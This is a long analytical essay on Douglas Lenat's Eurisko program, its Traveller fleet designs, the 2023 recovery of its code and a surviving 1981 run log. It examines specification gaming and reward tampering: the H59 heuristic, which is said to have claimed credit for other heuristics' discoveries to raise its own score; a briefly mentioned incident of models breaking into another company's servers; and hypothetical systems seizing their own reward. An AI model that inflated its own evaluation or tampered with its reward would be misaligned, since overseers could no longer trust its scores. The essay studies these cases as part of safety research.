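Wikipedia's editors have updated the pages without changing the doubtful parts. The article on reward hacking now covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, but it still has its two small errors about H59. The article on Eurisko now mentions the discovery of the source code in 2023 and a 2024 demonstration of it running, but it keeps the doubtful claims about both fleets.

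A third article, on the TCS rulebook, calls TCS one of the first games "to be mastered by a computer". That is a stronger claim than any in the Krakovna list, and the article doesn't mention Lenat, who played in person.

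## Why could outsiders not check Lenat's claims for forty years?

Lenat wrote at length about Eurisko but never published its code. In 1984 he moved on to Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in a vast number of everyday facts, and nobody took over Eurisko. Anyone who doubted a claim could question Lenat, look for contradictions in his articles or try to build something similar. A few researchers did these things in the 1980s, though mostly with AM, which he had documented better.

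### What Lenat made available

AM was fairly open for its time. Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), lists the program's starting concepts and heuristics in English, prints a few of them in Lisp and includes traces of the program at work. On page 337, Lenat wrote, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" and told readers that the program's files were in his directory on a Stanford computer called SUMEX.

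Few people could take up the offer, because they needed access to that computer and the right version of Lisp. White_Flame, a pseudonymous programmer who helped find the files in 2023, writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that people at Stanford could get AM but that no copy had stayed publicly available.

Lenat made no such offer for Eurisko. His articles print sample units, such as the one for energy guns, but mostly describe the heuristics in English. Readers could learn what a heuristic was supposed to do, but they couldn't run it or see what else it did.

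Outsiders could at least compare Lenat's articles with each other. He put the work on the fleets at roughly 500 hours of computing in the first article of his series, in 1982, and at 1,300 hours in the main article a year later. The first article covers only the 1981 tournament, so the larger figure probably includes the second year's work.

Keeping code private was not unusual then. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, remembers visiting a leading university group with a system that translated stories from Spanish into English. He asked to try it with a few words, and after several more questions he learned that it could translate only one particular story. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) writes that around the same time he "poked at" what Lenat said he had done and came away unconvinced.

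### Did Lenat lose the code or refuse to share it?

People were still asking for Eurisko in the late 1990s. Choate (1998), in *Anyone know where to get EURISKO*, asked several mailing lists for a copy in any programming language, to convert to Perl and use for number theory. In *Re: EURISKO?*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied to Brian Williams, who believed that a friend had got a copy from Lenat and used it to develop a program for chat channels. Yudkowsky asked for the friend's address and reported that he had emailed Lenat at Lenat's company, Cycorp, and had no response. The friend's copy is not known to have surfaced.

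Later reports disagree about what Lenat said. According to White_Flame, Lenat told people who asked in recent decades that he hadn't kept a copy of either program. Others have written that he refused to release Eurisko, or that he said it was lost and was probably lying. Those who report a refusal don't quote it, and they may have inferred it from unanswered emails. Only Yudkowsky describes his own experience, which was that Lenat didn't reply.

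The reports conflict less than they seem to. A copy survived on Stanford's backup tapes, in Lenat's own area of the archive, but this doesn't show that he had one at home or knew what was on the tapes. The archive kept his files behind a password until he died. White_Flame attributes this to ordinary respect for a living person's privacy, not to a demand from Lenat. Lenat could also have had a commercial reason for keeping the code, since he originally meant Cyc to supply Eurisko with general knowledge, but there is no evidence that Cycorp ever used the code.

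So the charge that Lenat lied is unproven. It is easier to fault him for not publishing the code in 1983, when he certainly had it.

### Questions from colleagues

At least one colleague questioned Lenat's evidence before the first tournament. In January 1981, Daniel Bobrow read a paper on heuristics that Lenat had sent to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, Bobrow (1981) told Lenat that the paper read like a proposal to ARPA, the American defence agency that paid for much of the field's research, and not like a report of results. He asked whether Lenat had any heuristics for which he could actually plot the curves in the paper, and how much of the long example at the end was "proposed scenario" and how much was a program that was already running.

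Bobrow said the paper needed drastic revision before the journal could print it. The paper was probably an early version of the article that opened Lenat's series the following year, in which case the journal did its job. But Bobrow knew Lenat's work reasonably well and could talk to him about it. If Bobrow couldn't tell what the program did, readers who had only the printed articles were unlikely to do better.

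Stanford's own researchers reviewed Eurisko in May 1983. Barbara Hayes-Roth wrote the three-page report, with contributions from Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum. The library's catalogue lists it as *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983), with "Review" misspelled. It is in a folder of project reviews among Feigenbaum's papers.

The catalogue doesn't include the reviewers' conclusions or show whether they looked at the code, so the review's existence is not evidence for or against Lenat's claims. It also wasn't an outside review, since Feigenbaum had been on Lenat's thesis committee.

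### Ritchie and Hanna's critique of AM

Ritchie and Hanna, two researchers in Britain, published the most thorough criticism, which was about AM. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984), they argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without making clear what ideas they contained. They used AM as their example because it performed impressively but its techniques were obscure. The introduction, also printed in *AM* (1990), describes researchers who supply a written "theory" of how their program works that may not match the program in detail.

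Lenat saw the criticism well before it appeared, and by the end of October 1982 he had drafted a reply to its individual points. These are the main ones, with his answers:

- **How many rules did AM have?** The thesis lists more than 240 separate heuristics. Lenat explained that he had often written several of them as one large block of Lisp, so in that sense the program had about 150.
- **How did AM find new tasks when it ran low?** The thesis was unclear about this. Lenat kept the rules for suggesting tasks in a single list, and AM ran all of them whenever the priority of its best task fell below a threshold, which changed slowly over time.
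- **How could a rule depend on what other rules had tried?** AM went through the relevant rules twice and kept a detailed record of its work on the task, so a rule could check whether the others had found anything.
- **Was AM's control structure really as simple as the thesis claimed?** Lenat insisted that it was. The complicated part was some of the rules, and he admitted that he had not described those in enough detail.

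The last answer is a large concession, because Lenat's thesis had presented AM as a simple loop driven by a large body of heuristics, which suggested that its success came from the heuristics. Readers couldn't judge whether that was true if the thesis didn't describe them properly. One rule, for instance, counts a certain kind of conjecture as interesting if it is "frequently used", without specifying how often that is. Other rules are more exact, such as one that proposes a weaker version of a test if ten times as many things fail the test as pass it.

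The journal printed Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, directly after the critique. They agreed that Lenat should have provided the code. They blamed some of the problems on misreading and admitted that others were real inconsistencies in the thesis. Lenat had been changing AM daily while he wrote, partly because the computer kept running out of memory. They also said that the code behind most of the vague terms, such as "not very often", was trivial.

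But they also noticed that short Lisp versions of ideas like "similar to" and "not often" happened to work well in elementary mathematics, so this trivial code contained a good deal of knowledge about the subject that nobody had deliberately put there. Ritchie and Hanna had complained that loose English might be hiding important parts of AM, and the reply largely confirms this. This doesn't mean AM failed to make its discoveries, and neither side's argument depends on its having failed.

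Lenat wrote in his draft that he strongly agreed with the moral of the critique and only wished its authors had picked somebody else's program. He added that he wouldn't address their plea for better standards of reporting. That month he finished revising his main article on Eurisko, which came out without the code.

### How much of the criticism applies to Eurisko?

We can't infer anything about Eurisko from the specific discrepancies in AM, such as the miscount of its rules, because Lenat had learned from AM that it was better to keep rules separate, and in Eurisko he split heuristics into many small pieces.

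Eurisko was even harder for critics to check than AM. They had only a few articles about it, none with a full list of its heuristics, whereas the AM thesis ran to over 300 pages and listed every heuristic in the program.

Lenat and Brown conceded that turning large pieces of AM's code into brief English phrases had left out exceptional cases and made the descriptions less accurate. The same may be true of Lenat's paragraph on the self-crediting heuristic (H59), which is also a brief English description of a piece of code. H59 may have had other conditions, or done more than add its name to conjectures, and Lenat may have left this out to keep the story short. This is a reason to be careful with the details, but not to think that he made H59 up.

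Eurisko's case is better than AM's because its fleets had to beat opponents Lenat didn't control. AM mostly rediscovered mathematics he already knew, so a critic could suspect him of steering it. Lenat was also frank about removing bad heuristics from Eurisko every morning.

But nobody outside could test Lenat's explanations of Eurisko's results. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, counted three explanations that Lenat had given for AM in eleven years. The first was its heuristics, which AM couldn't add to. The second was the close match between Lisp and mathematics, which Lenat also applied to Eurisko. The third, in an article with Feigenbaum, was that both programs lacked common-sense knowledge. Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of these rigorously, and called AM a "methodological failure".

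This is a little harsh, because Lenat had experimented with AM in his thesis. He changed its starting concepts and heuristics and found that AM withstood many changes, though a few concepts, such as equality, had a very large effect. But Dietterich was right that the experiments hadn't settled why AM worked. He guessed that interesting concepts were so common in the space AM searched that almost any method would find some. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already written a set of operations that found many of AM's concepts by brute force, including addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms.

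### Haase's reconstruction

Ken Haase at MIT went furthest in rebuilding Lenat's programs. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) calls his program, Cyrano, a "thoughtful reimplementation" of Eurisko. He worked from Lenat's publications and scattered conversations with him, and spent some hours using Eurisko at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. His account is valuable because he was from another university and could confirm that there was a working program, but he doesn't say that he read its code.

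The first version of Haase's program copied most of Eurisko's control structure and its way of representing concepts. He estimated that it duplicated about half of what Lenat had reported for AM. So the published descriptions were good enough to build a program that made some of the same discoveries, which would have been unlikely if Lenat had made up how AM worked. But Haase's estimate covers only AM, the simpler program. He reports no fleets and nothing like H59, and he doesn't explain whether the other half was missing because Lenat's descriptions had gaps or because his program was unfinished.

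The work also exposed a weakness in AM's most famous step, from sets to numbers. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO*, traces it to a single heuristic called CANONIZE. It took two tests, one looser than the other, and looked for a function *f* that connected them:

*x* and *y* pass the looser test exactly when *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) pass the stricter one.

AM gave CANONIZE two tests for comparing lists, the looser "same size" and the stricter "equal". CANONIZE's solution was to replace every element of a list with the symbol T. The lists (A B C) and (D E F) have the same size but aren't equal, and both become (T T T). Lists of different sizes become rows of Ts of different lengths. AM could then use these rows as numbers, with (T T T) standing for three.

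Lenat, not AM, recognised the rows of Ts as numbers and named them. CANONIZE never worked again, because it could recognise only a few changes to the structure of a list, and a row of identical symbols gave it nothing more to find. Haase concluded that its first success was bound to make it obsolete. This fits Dietterich's suspicion that AM owed much to its starting point. Haase also worked out that multiplication was only one small change away from AM's initial definitions and divisors five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. But he gave AM more credit than Dietterich did for forming the concepts that made those discoveries look interesting.

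Haase then dropped Eurisko's ranking of tasks by priority, and later the kind of language in which Lenat had written its units. These changes may have been improvements, but they made Cyrano less useful as a check on Eurisko. *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a later discussion on LessWrong, found essentially no other follow-up work on Eurisko. It also mentions that Yudkowsky disputed Haase's claim to have improved on Eurisko.

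### Could a simpler program have found the fleet?

The fleets look easier to test than AM's mathematics, because the game has published rules. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, another LessWrong discussion, begins with a proposal to design a fleet using ordinary machine learning and genetic programming. Its author suspected that Lenat's win showed more about TCS than about Eurisko. If the fleets mostly decide the battles, anyone who can simulate enough battles should find a winning fleet. He preferred using ordinary techniques to rebuilding Eurisko, partly because Yudkowsky had worried that a new Eurisko could be dangerous.

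Someone asked how he would know if he had succeeded. He found a copy of the 1981 listing and suggested checking whether his program's fleet resembled Lenat's. The discussion includes no result, and no completed attempt is known.

Resemblance to the listing would be a weak test anyway, because someone who has seen the listing can easily push a program towards it, for example by choosing a helpful starting fleet. A better test would be to have the program's fleet fight the conventional fleets under the 1981 tournament rules, though the result would still leave the main question open.

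| Result | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search finds a fleet like Lenat's | The design didn't require Eurisko's special abilities | Whether Eurisko or Lenat found it in 1981 |
| Simple search finds a different fleet that wins | The rules had several weaknesses | Why Lenat ended up with his |
| Simple search finds nothing good | The problem is hard, or the search was poor | Whether the program or Lenat overcame the difficulty |

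According to the proposal, failure would be evidence of something special about Eurisko. But it would be equally good evidence of something special about Lenat. Success would be more informative, because it would make Lenat's account of the design easier to believe and the program less impressive. The 1981 runner-up had, after all, designed a similar fleet without Eurisko.

### The sceptics and the public win

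Some sceptics doubt that Eurisko worked as advertised, because Lenat did so little to let anyone check. They are also surprised that researchers and textbook authors took his word for it. The usual reply is that he won a public tournament. *Traveller* had some extremely dedicated players, and a newcomer was unlikely to beat them two years in a row without an unusual advantage.

The sceptics can accept all this and still argue that Lenat's advantage was having a computer. He was probably the only entrant who could simulate thousands of battles, and a plain simulator might have been enough if he judged the results himself. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of replication suspects that Lenat gave Eurisko too much credit, even at 40%, because he was promoting his software. The tournament can't settle this, since the same ships would have won whoever designed them.

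A stronger objection comes from comparing Lenat's stories with the rulebooks. One sceptic did this and concluded that several of the stories were impossible, starting with the one about damaged ships that sank themselves. He read the rules as allowing ships to fire only on the enemy, so he concluded that the story had to be made up.

In 1983, 26 years before Gladwell's article, Lenat published the story of a damaged ship that sank itself to keep up the fleet's agility, so the story can't be a late fabrication or a trick of his memory in old age. He left it out of his main article on Eurisko but included it in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, published the same year, as an example of how the new rules of 1982 had opened up more loopholes than they closed. He didn't say that any ship had done this in an actual match, and whether the 1982 tournament rules allowed it is still uncertain.

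The sceptic also rejects the same article's story about fuel tankers. Lenat wrote that the rules made each fleet hold back a share of its tonnage as tankers, and that Eurisko's heuristics led to the idea of using warships as the tankers, so that damaged ships at the front could change places with fresh ones. The sceptic found no such minimum in the rules. But players quote a very similar 1981 rule about fuel capacity, and the published listing supports Lenat on this point, because his fleet met that rule with the help of the armed Quellers.

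The sceptic's objection to the lifeboat is only partly convincing. If a fleet without working weapons automatically lost, as he says, an unarmed lifeboat couldn't have saved a fleet by itself. But Lenat's threat in the final depended on repairing his other ships, so he would still have had weapons. The sceptic also recalls that people who ran the tournament denied threatening to cancel it. He couldn't provide a source when someone asked for one, so the only evidence on this point is his memory and Lenat's own account.

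## What can be checked now that the code has been recovered?

Lenat's files in SAILDART were password-protected until he died in August 2023. On 24 November, an online chat about AM prompted White_Flame to look for it. "AM" is useless as a search term, so White_Flame searched for TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6, file names Lenat had given in his thesis. The search led to SAILDART and the files from Lenat's time at Stanford, including an index Lenat had made.

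### From file names to a running program

AM had its own area in the archive. The archive also held the Eurisko and *Traveller* files, but these were harder to tell apart, and at first nobody was sure which made up Eurisko. White_Flame thought Eurisko "might be complete" and put the files for both programs on GitHub. By 2 January 2024, White_Flame had also written a rough guide that groups Lenat's files by topic.

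Even for AM, the better documented program, the recovered files don't form a single dated version. According to the notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, White_Flame's collection of the AM files, CON6 is much newer than the rest, and TOP6 was at some point split into two files. The archive still has older versions of CON6, which may be the ones that belong with the others. So files with the right names may never have run together as one program. The risk of mismatched files is greater for Eurisko, since Lenat never published a list of its files.

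A programmer posting as seveno4 then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes", in the words White_Flame quotes. It runs on Medley, a revived version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat used. A few of Interlisp's original developers started the revival in 2020. The Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms in one sentence that Eurisko now runs on Medley. Seveno4 has published Lenat's source with instructions for compiling and loading its main file, so anyone can repeat this.

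The recovered program runs, which is good evidence that much of it survived but weaker evidence that nothing is missing. A missing function usually causes an error in Lisp only when the program tries to call it, so Eurisko could load normally and work for hours before one was called.

Neither seveno4's instructions nor the Medley report describes anything the restored program has discovered. Both describe starting the program afresh from source files, without whatever the original program had learned by 1982. No published study of the restored program's output is known as of October 2026.

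### A log from March 1981

At least one log of an original run also survives among Lenat's files. It begins at 6:50 p.m. on 29 March 1981, about three months before the first tournament, and breaks off during the 294th task. Its memory messages suggest that the program was running on a mainframe.

Eurisko starts by looking for examples of number concepts, and quickly finds 200 examples of odd numbers. It has more trouble with perfect squares, because it has no record yet of squaring anything. It suspends that task, squares some numbers, and returns to the task with 200 results. The agenda works here much as Lenat described it in his articles.

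After a few more concepts, the program reaches the heuristic H1. Under H1, if an action sometimes gives valuable results but fails more than four-fifths of the time, Eurisko should look for more specialised versions of it. H1 meets its own conditions, so Eurisko makes five altered copies of it, each with one slot changed.

The log contains 23 new units in all. Eurisko destroys ten of them as duplicates of existing units and keeps 13, of which 11 are heuristics:

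| New heuristic | What Eurisko changed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| H1-1 | "Specializations" to "SubSlots" in an action | Proposes a different kind of task |
| H1-2 | The name H1 to H1-1 in an action | Rates conjectures by H1-1's Worth |
| H1-3, H1-5 | "Applics" to "IndirectApplics" in a condition | Applies in different cases |
| H1-4, H19-1, H19-3, H5-3 | A number in the code that prints a message | Changes only when the message appears |
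| H19-2 | "Slot" to "NonCriterialSlot" in a condition | Compares fewer slots when looking for duplicates |
| H5-1 | "Slot" to "ReprConcept" in an action | Looks for things to change in a broader class |
| H5-2 | The name H5 to H5-1 in an action | Gives H5-1 credit for H5-2's proposals |

So Eurisko did apply heuristics to heuristics, including to themselves, before it played any wargames. But none of these changes looks like an important discovery, and four of the 11 affect only what appears on the screen. One rejected copy differed from its original only in its English description, which began "Plan new Plan concepts concepts".

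In a file dated two days before this run, Greiner wrote that the user was still making almost all the significant changes, though he expected Eurisko to improve itself soon. His main illustration is a conversation, which he labels imaginary, in which the program discusses chip design with an engineer and remembers what a stencil is from its knowledge of art. The log supports his account of the user's role and shows that Eurisko's actual abilities that week were much simpler than those in the imaginary conversation.

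### Did Worth work as Lenat described?

The ratings in the log are detailed enough to work out some of the arithmetic behind them. After making a new unit, Eurisko adds a task to look for examples or uses of it. These are the ratings of five such tasks:

| New unit | Its Worth | Rating of the task |
|---|---|---|
| H19-4, first attempt | 150 | 426 |
| H19-4, second attempt | 814 | 758 |
| H5-4 | 291 | 496 |
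| Examples-1 | 175 | 438 |
| Worth-1 | 71 | 386 |

Each rating is the average of the unit's Worth and 702, rounded down. The 702 is apparently the Worth of H4, a heuristic for gathering data about new concepts. The formula confirms that a higher Worth could give a unit higher priority in the program.

H19-4 also shows that a heuristic could gain Worth without doing anything. Eurisko was generalising H19, a heuristic that removes duplicate units, by trying changes to one slot at a time. When it reached the Worth slot, it replaced 150 with 814, because generalising a number in this program seems to have meant choosing a larger one. The copy, H19-4, was no better than the original at anything, but the rating of the task of studying it rose from 426 to 758.

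Eurisko destroyed H19-4, a copy of H19 with a changed Worth, because its test for duplicates ignored the Worth slot and so treated the two as identical. If Eurisko had also changed one of the slots that the test compared, the copy would probably have survived with its new score.

Eurisko then ran the task of studying H19-4 after destroying H19-4, and it did the same with other units it had just destroyed. This is relevant to the story of the self-deleting heuristic because removing a heuristic evidently didn't clear every task connected with it. However, these tasks were about the destroyed units, and the log has no example of a task proposed by a heuristic that Eurisko later destroyed.

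A second weakness appears when the program first reaches H19. H1 and three of its copies recommend making specialised versions of H19. H1 has a Worth of 714 and H19 has 150, so a recommendation from H1 alone should give the task a rating of 432, but it is rated 632, with three conjectures listed as reasons. The two extra reasons add 200, which is consistent with the 100 that a second reason adds elsewhere in the log.

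The three reasons were the same, because H1-2 and H1-4 had the same conditions as H1 and proposed the same task, but Eurisko counted them as independent. The third copy, H1-1, proposed a slightly different task, which stayed at 432. A heuristic with many copies could therefore push the tasks it proposed up the agenda even if none of the copies was right.

Conjectures have a similar problem. The log prints the code that H1-2 uses to rate a new conjecture, and if "average" has its ordinary meaning there, the calculation is:

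*conjecture's Worth* = ½ × *N* + ¼ × (*heuristic's Worth* + *subject's Worth*)

*N* measures how close the share of good results is to one in ten. The formula uses H1-1 because of the change of name, but the original would have used H1. Raising that heuristic's Worth from 714 to 999 would add about 71 points to every conjecture, regardless of its quality. If Eurisko then rewarded heuristics for conjectures with a high Worth, an overrated heuristic would be more likely to stay overrated.

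### How heuristics claimed credit

The self-crediting heuristic (H59) reportedly gained its Worth by adding its name to other discoveries. In the log, heuristics do write names into CreditTo, a task's list of who deserves credit. For example, when H5 proposes a task, its own code adds "H5" to the front of the existing list.

Eurisko could edit that name like any other word in the code. In H5-2 it replaced "H5" with "H5-1", so H5-2 would have credited its own proposals to a different heuristic. Nothing in the printed lines checks whether the named heuristic did the work. The log ends before H5-2 can act, but H1-1 does act. Its credit line still names H1, so its task of looking for "SubSlots" of H19, which came to nothing, went on the agenda credited to H1.

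The old name was there because the copy had changed a different word. The program did not assess whether H1 deserved some credit for its copy's work, though one could argue that H1 did.

These cases make Lenat's paragraph on H59 easier to believe, because they show that ordinary edits can misdirect credit without any attempt to gain from it. In his account, however, H59 was credited for work it had no part in. That would also require code that searches finished work for things with a high Worth and writes to their records.

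The log also doesn't show the step that rewarded false credit, in which a heuristic gains Worth because its name is on a list. The procedure for this, if it survives, should be in the source code, and finding it is probably the most useful way to check the story. No published analysis of the procedure is known.

### Is H59 in the files?

H59 isn't in the March log. The log has H1 through H19 without a gap, plus nine heuristics with names like H5Good and HAvoid2AND. HAvoid2AND may be connected with Lenat's story about the rule against replacing AND with OR, but the log doesn't show that heuristic's contents. A later version of Eurisko could have had many more heuristics.

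Lenat wrote that Eurisko had produced a heuristic called H59, but the heuristics that Eurisko produces in the log take their parent's name and a number, such as H1-3. "H59" looks like the name of a heuristic that a person typed in. Lenat may have changed the naming system later, or given the heuristic a simpler name when he decided to keep it or write about it. Searching the source code for "H59" is therefore not enough, because the same heuristic could be there under a name like H9-2. Lenat may also have deleted it without ever saving it.

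There is also a clue about when H59 appeared. According to Johnson, H59 put its name in MyCreator slots. In the log, Eurisko works through the units for more than 50 slots, including one called Creditors but not MyCreator. The energy gun's unit did have a MyCreator slot when Lenat made it on 4 June. If Johnson had the right slot, H59 probably appeared after the end of March, when Lenat had changed how the program kept its records. The clue is weak because the logged run ended early and Johnson may have used the name of a newer slot for an older one.

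Lenat said he added protected code after H59. The edit to H19-4's score shows that heuristics' Worth slots could be changed in March 1981. The names of two slots in the log, DontCopy and DoubleCheck, suggest precautions, but more against careless copying than against false credit. If Lenat added the protected code later, it may be in a later file or in none. Checking for it would require finding the code that changes Worth and testing whether a heuristic could alter that code. No published test of this kind is known.

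### The *Traveller* files

The log covers only mathematics, Lisp and the program's own parts. It contains no starships, as expected for a log from more than two months before Lenat finished typing in the game.

White_Flame also found *Traveller* files in the archive, and the people restoring the program promised to release them later. It isn't publicly known whether all 146 units are in the archive. The archive runs late enough to include them, since it contains Housman's draft of February 1982, but Lenat could have kept them on another computer.

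The energy gun is a good first thing to check, because Lenat printed its unit in 1983 with its scores and the minute it was created. If a file has the same unit with the same creation time, the file probably belongs to the version of the program that played the game. A copy of the unit with the original Worth of 500 and no record of battles would be even more useful, because it would show what Lenat gave the program before it learned anything.

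Any saved fleets could be compared with the one GDW published. According to the listing that collins355 transcribed, ten ships travel inside larger ones, and these must be the seven Wasps and three Bees. A saved fleet that matched the listing in such details would almost certainly be the tournament fleet or a close variant of it.

Such a file would show that the design was on Lenat's computer but not who thought of it. The MyCreator slots could help with that. If the slot for the rule about choosing near-extreme values lists another heuristic, that would support Lenat's claim that Eurisko found the design rules, but if it lists Lenat, the program would deserve less credit. The names in these slots could also be wrong, as H59 is supposed to have shown.

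### The version that Lenat used at Xerox

The biggest gap in the recovered material comes from Lenat's move from the Stanford mainframe to Xerox machines. People usually kept Interlisp programs on the mainframe as source files, which the laboratory's backup tapes preserved. On the Xerox machines, a programmer could work for months inside one running system and save an "image", a snapshot of its whole memory, including every function and piece of data.

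After the code was found, a programmer who had worked with Lenat at the start of Cyc recalled that Lenat had worked this way in his office at Xerox, using an image that was then about three years old. The programmer was certain that no backup tape had held it for nearly forty years. If Lenat used that image for Eurisko, as seems likely, it went back to about 1981 and included the work on both fleets.

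The image would have been hard to understand even in 1984. The same programmer recalled that it was full of forgotten leftovers with unpredictable effects on the code, and insisted on writing Cyc from scratch, from source files on a different machine. Some of Eurisko's behaviour could have depended on such leftovers, for instance a function that Lenat had changed but never written to a file. A clean copy of the source would then behave differently even if Lenat had saved every file he meant to save.

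If a copy turned up, somebody might be able to run it. The Medley Interlisp Project has archives of old memory images and reported some progress in 2024 with running them. But those images come from later versions of the system, and nobody has reported finding Lenat's.

The Stanford files are therefore best for studying how Eurisko worked around the spring of 1981. They are a less reliable guide to the program that designed the fleets a few months later, and they may be missing most of what it learned.

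### What a new run could show

Anyone who wants to test the stories with the restored program could first compare it with the March log. They could check whether its first pass starts with odd numbers and rates the search for examples at 849, and whether H1 applies to itself. The two are unlikely to match exactly over hundreds of tasks, because Eurisko chose many of its changes at random, but the starting units and ratings should agree if the versions are close.

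The quickest way to test the H59 story would be to write a heuristic that adds its name to every valuable conjecture, instead of waiting for one to appear, and then watch its Worth. If the Worth climbed towards 1000 while the heuristic did nothing else, Lenat's account of the weakness would be right for the version tested. If the Worth didn't change, that version might already include the repair, or might lack the procedure that once rewarded discoverers. The same approach would work for the self-deleting heuristic. A programmer could add a rule that calls for removing all machine-made heuristics, mark it as machine-made, and count how many others are removed before it is.

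Finding out whether Eurisko could have *produced* H59 would take many runs. If 300 runs from the same starting point produced nothing like it, the chance of its appearing in one such run would probably be below 1%. But Lenat ran the program for far longer than anyone is likely to run a demonstration, and he changed it as he went, so a failure to produce H59 under one set of conditions would be weak evidence about whether it could have appeared under his.

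No known record lists the heuristics that Lenat removed or rewarded by hand. The program also depended on his answers as it ran. The run in the March log, for example, breaks off while Eurisko is waiting for an answer about whether to make something called H3-1-3 into a unit. A new user who answered such questions differently would get a different program after a few hundred tasks.

A successful run could make a story much more believable by showing that the program was capable of what Lenat reported. Showing that the event took place in 1981 or 1982 would still require another log or a dated file containing H59.

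| Claim | Status | Evidence so far, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A working Eurisko existed before the first tournament | Checked | The log of 29 March 1981; the source also runs today |
| Heuristics could change other heuristics and themselves | Checked | H1 led to five altered copies of H1 |
| Worth affected what the program did next | Checked | Task ratings in the log |
| Heuristics wrote names into the record of credit | Checked for H1 and H5 | Their code in the log |
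| Being named as a discoverer raised a heuristic's Worth | Checkable but unchecked | The procedure that changed Worth |
| A heuristic could raise its Worth by claiming others' discoveries | Checkable but unchecked | A test with a heuristic written for the purpose |
| Lenat protected some of the code after H59 | Checkable if the right version survives, but unchecked | The code that controlled Worth and credit, with a date |
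| Lenat typed in 146 *Traveller* units | Checkable if the files survive, but unchecked | A count of the units |
| The program could find a fleet like the one of 1981 | Checkable if the units and simulator survive, but unchecked | A run from Lenat's starting fleet |
| H59 appeared by itself and reached 999 | Probably beyond the code's reach | A saved copy of H59 or a log of that run |
| The self-deleting heuristic was among the first to go | Probably beyond the code's reach | A log of that run |
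| Eurisko fought 10,000 battles, or ran for 1,300 hours | Beyond the code's reach | Records from the Xerox machines |
| Lenat deserved 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40% | Beyond the code's reach | A record of his decisions each morning |
| Opponents resigned, and the organisers asked Lenat to stay away | Beyond the code's reach | Testimony or papers from other people |

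## Which AI safety arguments depend on the doubtful details?

Researchers may never find a log of the self-crediting heuristic (H59) at work, or a record of what Lenat removed each morning. How much this matters depends on what a writer is using Eurisko to argue. A writer needs very little evidence to show that rules can have loopholes, but a great deal to show that a program can keep improving itself. The best-known mistake in the retellings, the missing armour, affects neither argument.

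### Do the fleets count as specification gaming?

Writers on AI safety mostly cite the fleets to show that a program with a goal will find loopholes that people missed. Krakovna and colleagues make the general argument without mentioning Eurisko. If a specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer wanted, while a weaker one would have stayed closer. Getting the specification right therefore matters more as algorithms improve.

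The early accounts fit this well. The runner-up in 1981 departed somewhat from the conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Lenat, probably the only player able to simulate thousands of battles, departed furthest from it and won. Three kinds of fleet are weak evidence of a trend, but the pattern doesn't depend on the stories of stationary ships or ships that sank themselves.

Lenat was counting on loopholes. In his 1983 article, he wrote that any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to have rough edges, and that this "promised to aid us in our task". Other designers relied on ideas that hold in real life, while Eurisko had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Lenat saw nothing wrong with winning this way, because "our goal was to win the tournament".

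The fleets are an awkward example of specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the system's developers or users didn't intend it. The fleets don't meet this definition, because Lenat was both the developer and the user, and he got what he intended. H59 does meet it, since it scored 999 for something Lenat never wanted.

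The case for including the fleets has to rest on GDW's intentions instead. One example from Krakovna and colleagues is a student who copies homework to get good marks, meeting the teacher's objective without learning anything. Similarly, GDW wrote the rules and Lenat satisfied them with a fleet the company hadn't wanted. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it makes Lenat the student and Eurisko a tool he used to do the homework. It can't show a program defeating the intentions of the person running it, which is what worries people who build AI systems.

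The dataset *Goal Misgeneralisation* avoids this difficulty only by adding the "spirit of the game" to the program's intended goal. Without that phrase, the intended and misspecified goals would both be to win TCS games, so the example would not show misspecification.

Even from GDW's point of view, some features of the fleet are better examples of rule abuse than others. A player abuses a rule by satisfying it in a way that defeats its purpose, not merely by finding a best strategy that the designer failed to predict.

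| Feature | What the rule was presumably for | Specification gaming? | Support outside Lenat's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small, armoured ships | Fleets could have up to 100 ships | Doubtful; mainly an unexpected strategy | The published listing |
| One laser per ship, carried to absorb damage | Hits should cost a ship useful weapons | Yes | The listing, for the lasers |
| 101 people on a ship that needs 99 | Hits on the crew should weaken a ship | Yes | None |
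| A lifeboat that holds the line during repairs | Damaged ships should be able to return to battle | Yes | The listing has small, fast ships, but no source confirms the threat |

The Krakovna list uses the first of these as its example but describes it wrongly. The laser would be a better example, because it plainly defeats the purpose of a rule and the published listing supports it.

The fleets are also evidence only for loopholes in a written set of rules, which limits how far they can support a warning about AI systems in the real world. Lenat wrote that a discovery program can't go beyond what its simulator contains. Given a simulation of Newton's physics, it may find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. Eurisko could find a gap in the crew rule because Lenat had typed in the rule. Krakovna and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the problem extends beyond simulators, since designers also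 make false assumptions about the real world. For example, a system for managing traffic might exploit a security flaw that its designers never considered.

### Will a system corrupt its own evaluation if it can?

H59 appears in a different argument, about systems that can interfere with how people evaluate them. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. A specification always exists somewhere, as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, so a system acting in the real world might be able to change it. They give two hypothetical examples, a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach and a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

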